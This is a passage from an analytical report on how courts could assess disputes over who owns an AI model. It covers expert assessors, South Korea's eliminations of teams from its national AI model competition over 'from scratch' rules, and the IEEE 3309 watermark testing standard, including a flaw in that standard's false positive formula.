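For both kinds of mark, an assessor needs error rates measured after realistic tampering and documentation of each step. Tamim and Khan documented their work by hashing their files at every stage. Their check on repeatability was limited because they reran the experiments with the same random seed and got identical files. For a model watermark, the assessor should repeat the test with new keys and newly altered copies.

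Under the *Daubert* factors, a claimant who committed to a random key in advance has a strong answer on false matches. The claimant would have more difficulty with how often the test misses models altered by skilled thieves, and with general acceptance of the method. The opposing side could challenge a parameter comparison made without a key on the number and choice of its control models.

### Who could do the work

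Court-appointed experts are the most obvious candidates. US federal judges can appoint experts under Rule 706, although the parties usually hire their own, and the Beijing court relied on technical experts to compare the two comic effects. An assessor in a model dispute needs skills in machine learning, statistics and computer security, so a small team may work better than one person. Many people with these skills work for AI companies or receive funding from them, so the court would have to check for conflicts of interest.

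South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has some experience judging where a model came from, through its competition to develop national AI models. It assessed the first round with two public agencies, NIPA and TTA. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the ministry defines an independent model as one that the developer trained from scratch with its own architecture, data and training process. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, whose score was high enough to advance, because its model used encoder parameters from Alibaba's Qwen.

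*Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that the ministry put the burden of proof on the developer. A team that used open-source components had to show that it had reset the parameters and retrained them on its own data. Naver said that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Qwen's, but the ministry disregarded this explanation because it came after the evaluation had begun. A firm deadline stops a party from adapting its story, but an assessor in a theft case would need to allow late evidence when there was a good reason for the delay.

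A state evaluator can demand records because the developers want its support, but an accused company in a lawsuit has no such incentive to hand them over. The Korean evaluators were applying a rule about national independence, and Naver didn't dispute the encoder's origin. The Korea Herald's *Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule* reports criticism that reusing such components is standard practice and that a part from an American company might have met less scrutiny.

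The criteria also changed. Before the first results, Digital Today reported complaints that the government had no detailed definition of "from scratch", and the ministry later planned to refine the definition. In August the ministry eliminated the startup Motif, which had the highest benchmark score of the four remaining teams, 47 against 37 for Upstage. Motif asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry said it had agreed the criteria with the teams and called them a "moving target" that it changes every six months as AI advances (Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*). Changing the criteria may suit a competition, but the result of an ownership test should not depend on when it is run.

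A government that funds one of the parties may also find it hard to appear neutral. Upstage was competing in this project when Sionic AI accused it. A day after the accusation, Upstage held a public session before about 70 industry and government officials and a live online audience, which settled the matter faster than a court could have. But Upstage chose what to show, and Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that experts saw a need for an agreed verification procedure.

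### What the existing standards cover

Standards for testing model watermarks already exist. MPAI, a non-profit body that writes standards for AI-based data coding, developed a watermark specification that the engineering association IEEE approved as IEEE 3304 in November 2023. A later specification, which IEEE (2026) published as IEEE 3309 on 24 June 2026, also covers fingerprints. IEEE 3309 sets out how to measure whether a detector still works after someone has modified the model, how much computation the method needs, and how much a mark harms performance. MPAI says its watermark standard is meant to help providers qualify their products.

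Version 1.1 of MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) describes the robustness test. The tester takes M unmarked models and makes D marked versions of each, each with a different message. The tester then alters all M × (D + 1) models, runs the detector on them and counts its mistakes.

An assessor shouldn't use the specification's false positive figure without correcting it. The formula divides the number of false alarms by all M × (D + 1) models, although only the M unmarked ones can produce a false alarm. With ten unmarked models and nine marked versions of each, there are 100 models. If the detector wrongly flags five unmarked models, the formula gives 5 per cent, but a court would understand the false positive rate to be 50 per cent.

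The listed alterations include adding noise, pruning, quantisation to as few as 2 bits, further training for up to half the original number of passes through the data, distillation, and inserting two to four more marks. They don't include reordering or rescaling units. The procedure also assumes that a method's performance doesn't depend on which secret key is used, so it doesn't test for a claimant who has searched for a key that fits.

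MPAI (2026) has since applied the tests to three methods, all on models that process images, and does not cover cryptographic tools such as commitments. A French research group also reports laboratory tests of its own model watermark, TatouAI, under the IEEE 3309 standard (IP Paris, 2026).

A 2024 technical report from the European standards body ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models*, covers watermark removal, attempts to evade ownership checks, rival claims to the same model, and the reproducibility of training. The International Telecommunication Union is preparing guidelines on watermarks in digital content and data, according to its *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking*.

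IEEE 3309 could give an assessor a common set of alterations and a way to report results. For an ownership dispute, the assessor would also have to test reordering, rescaling and dummy neurons, calculate the false positive rate from unmarked models alone, and check when the claimant settled on its key.
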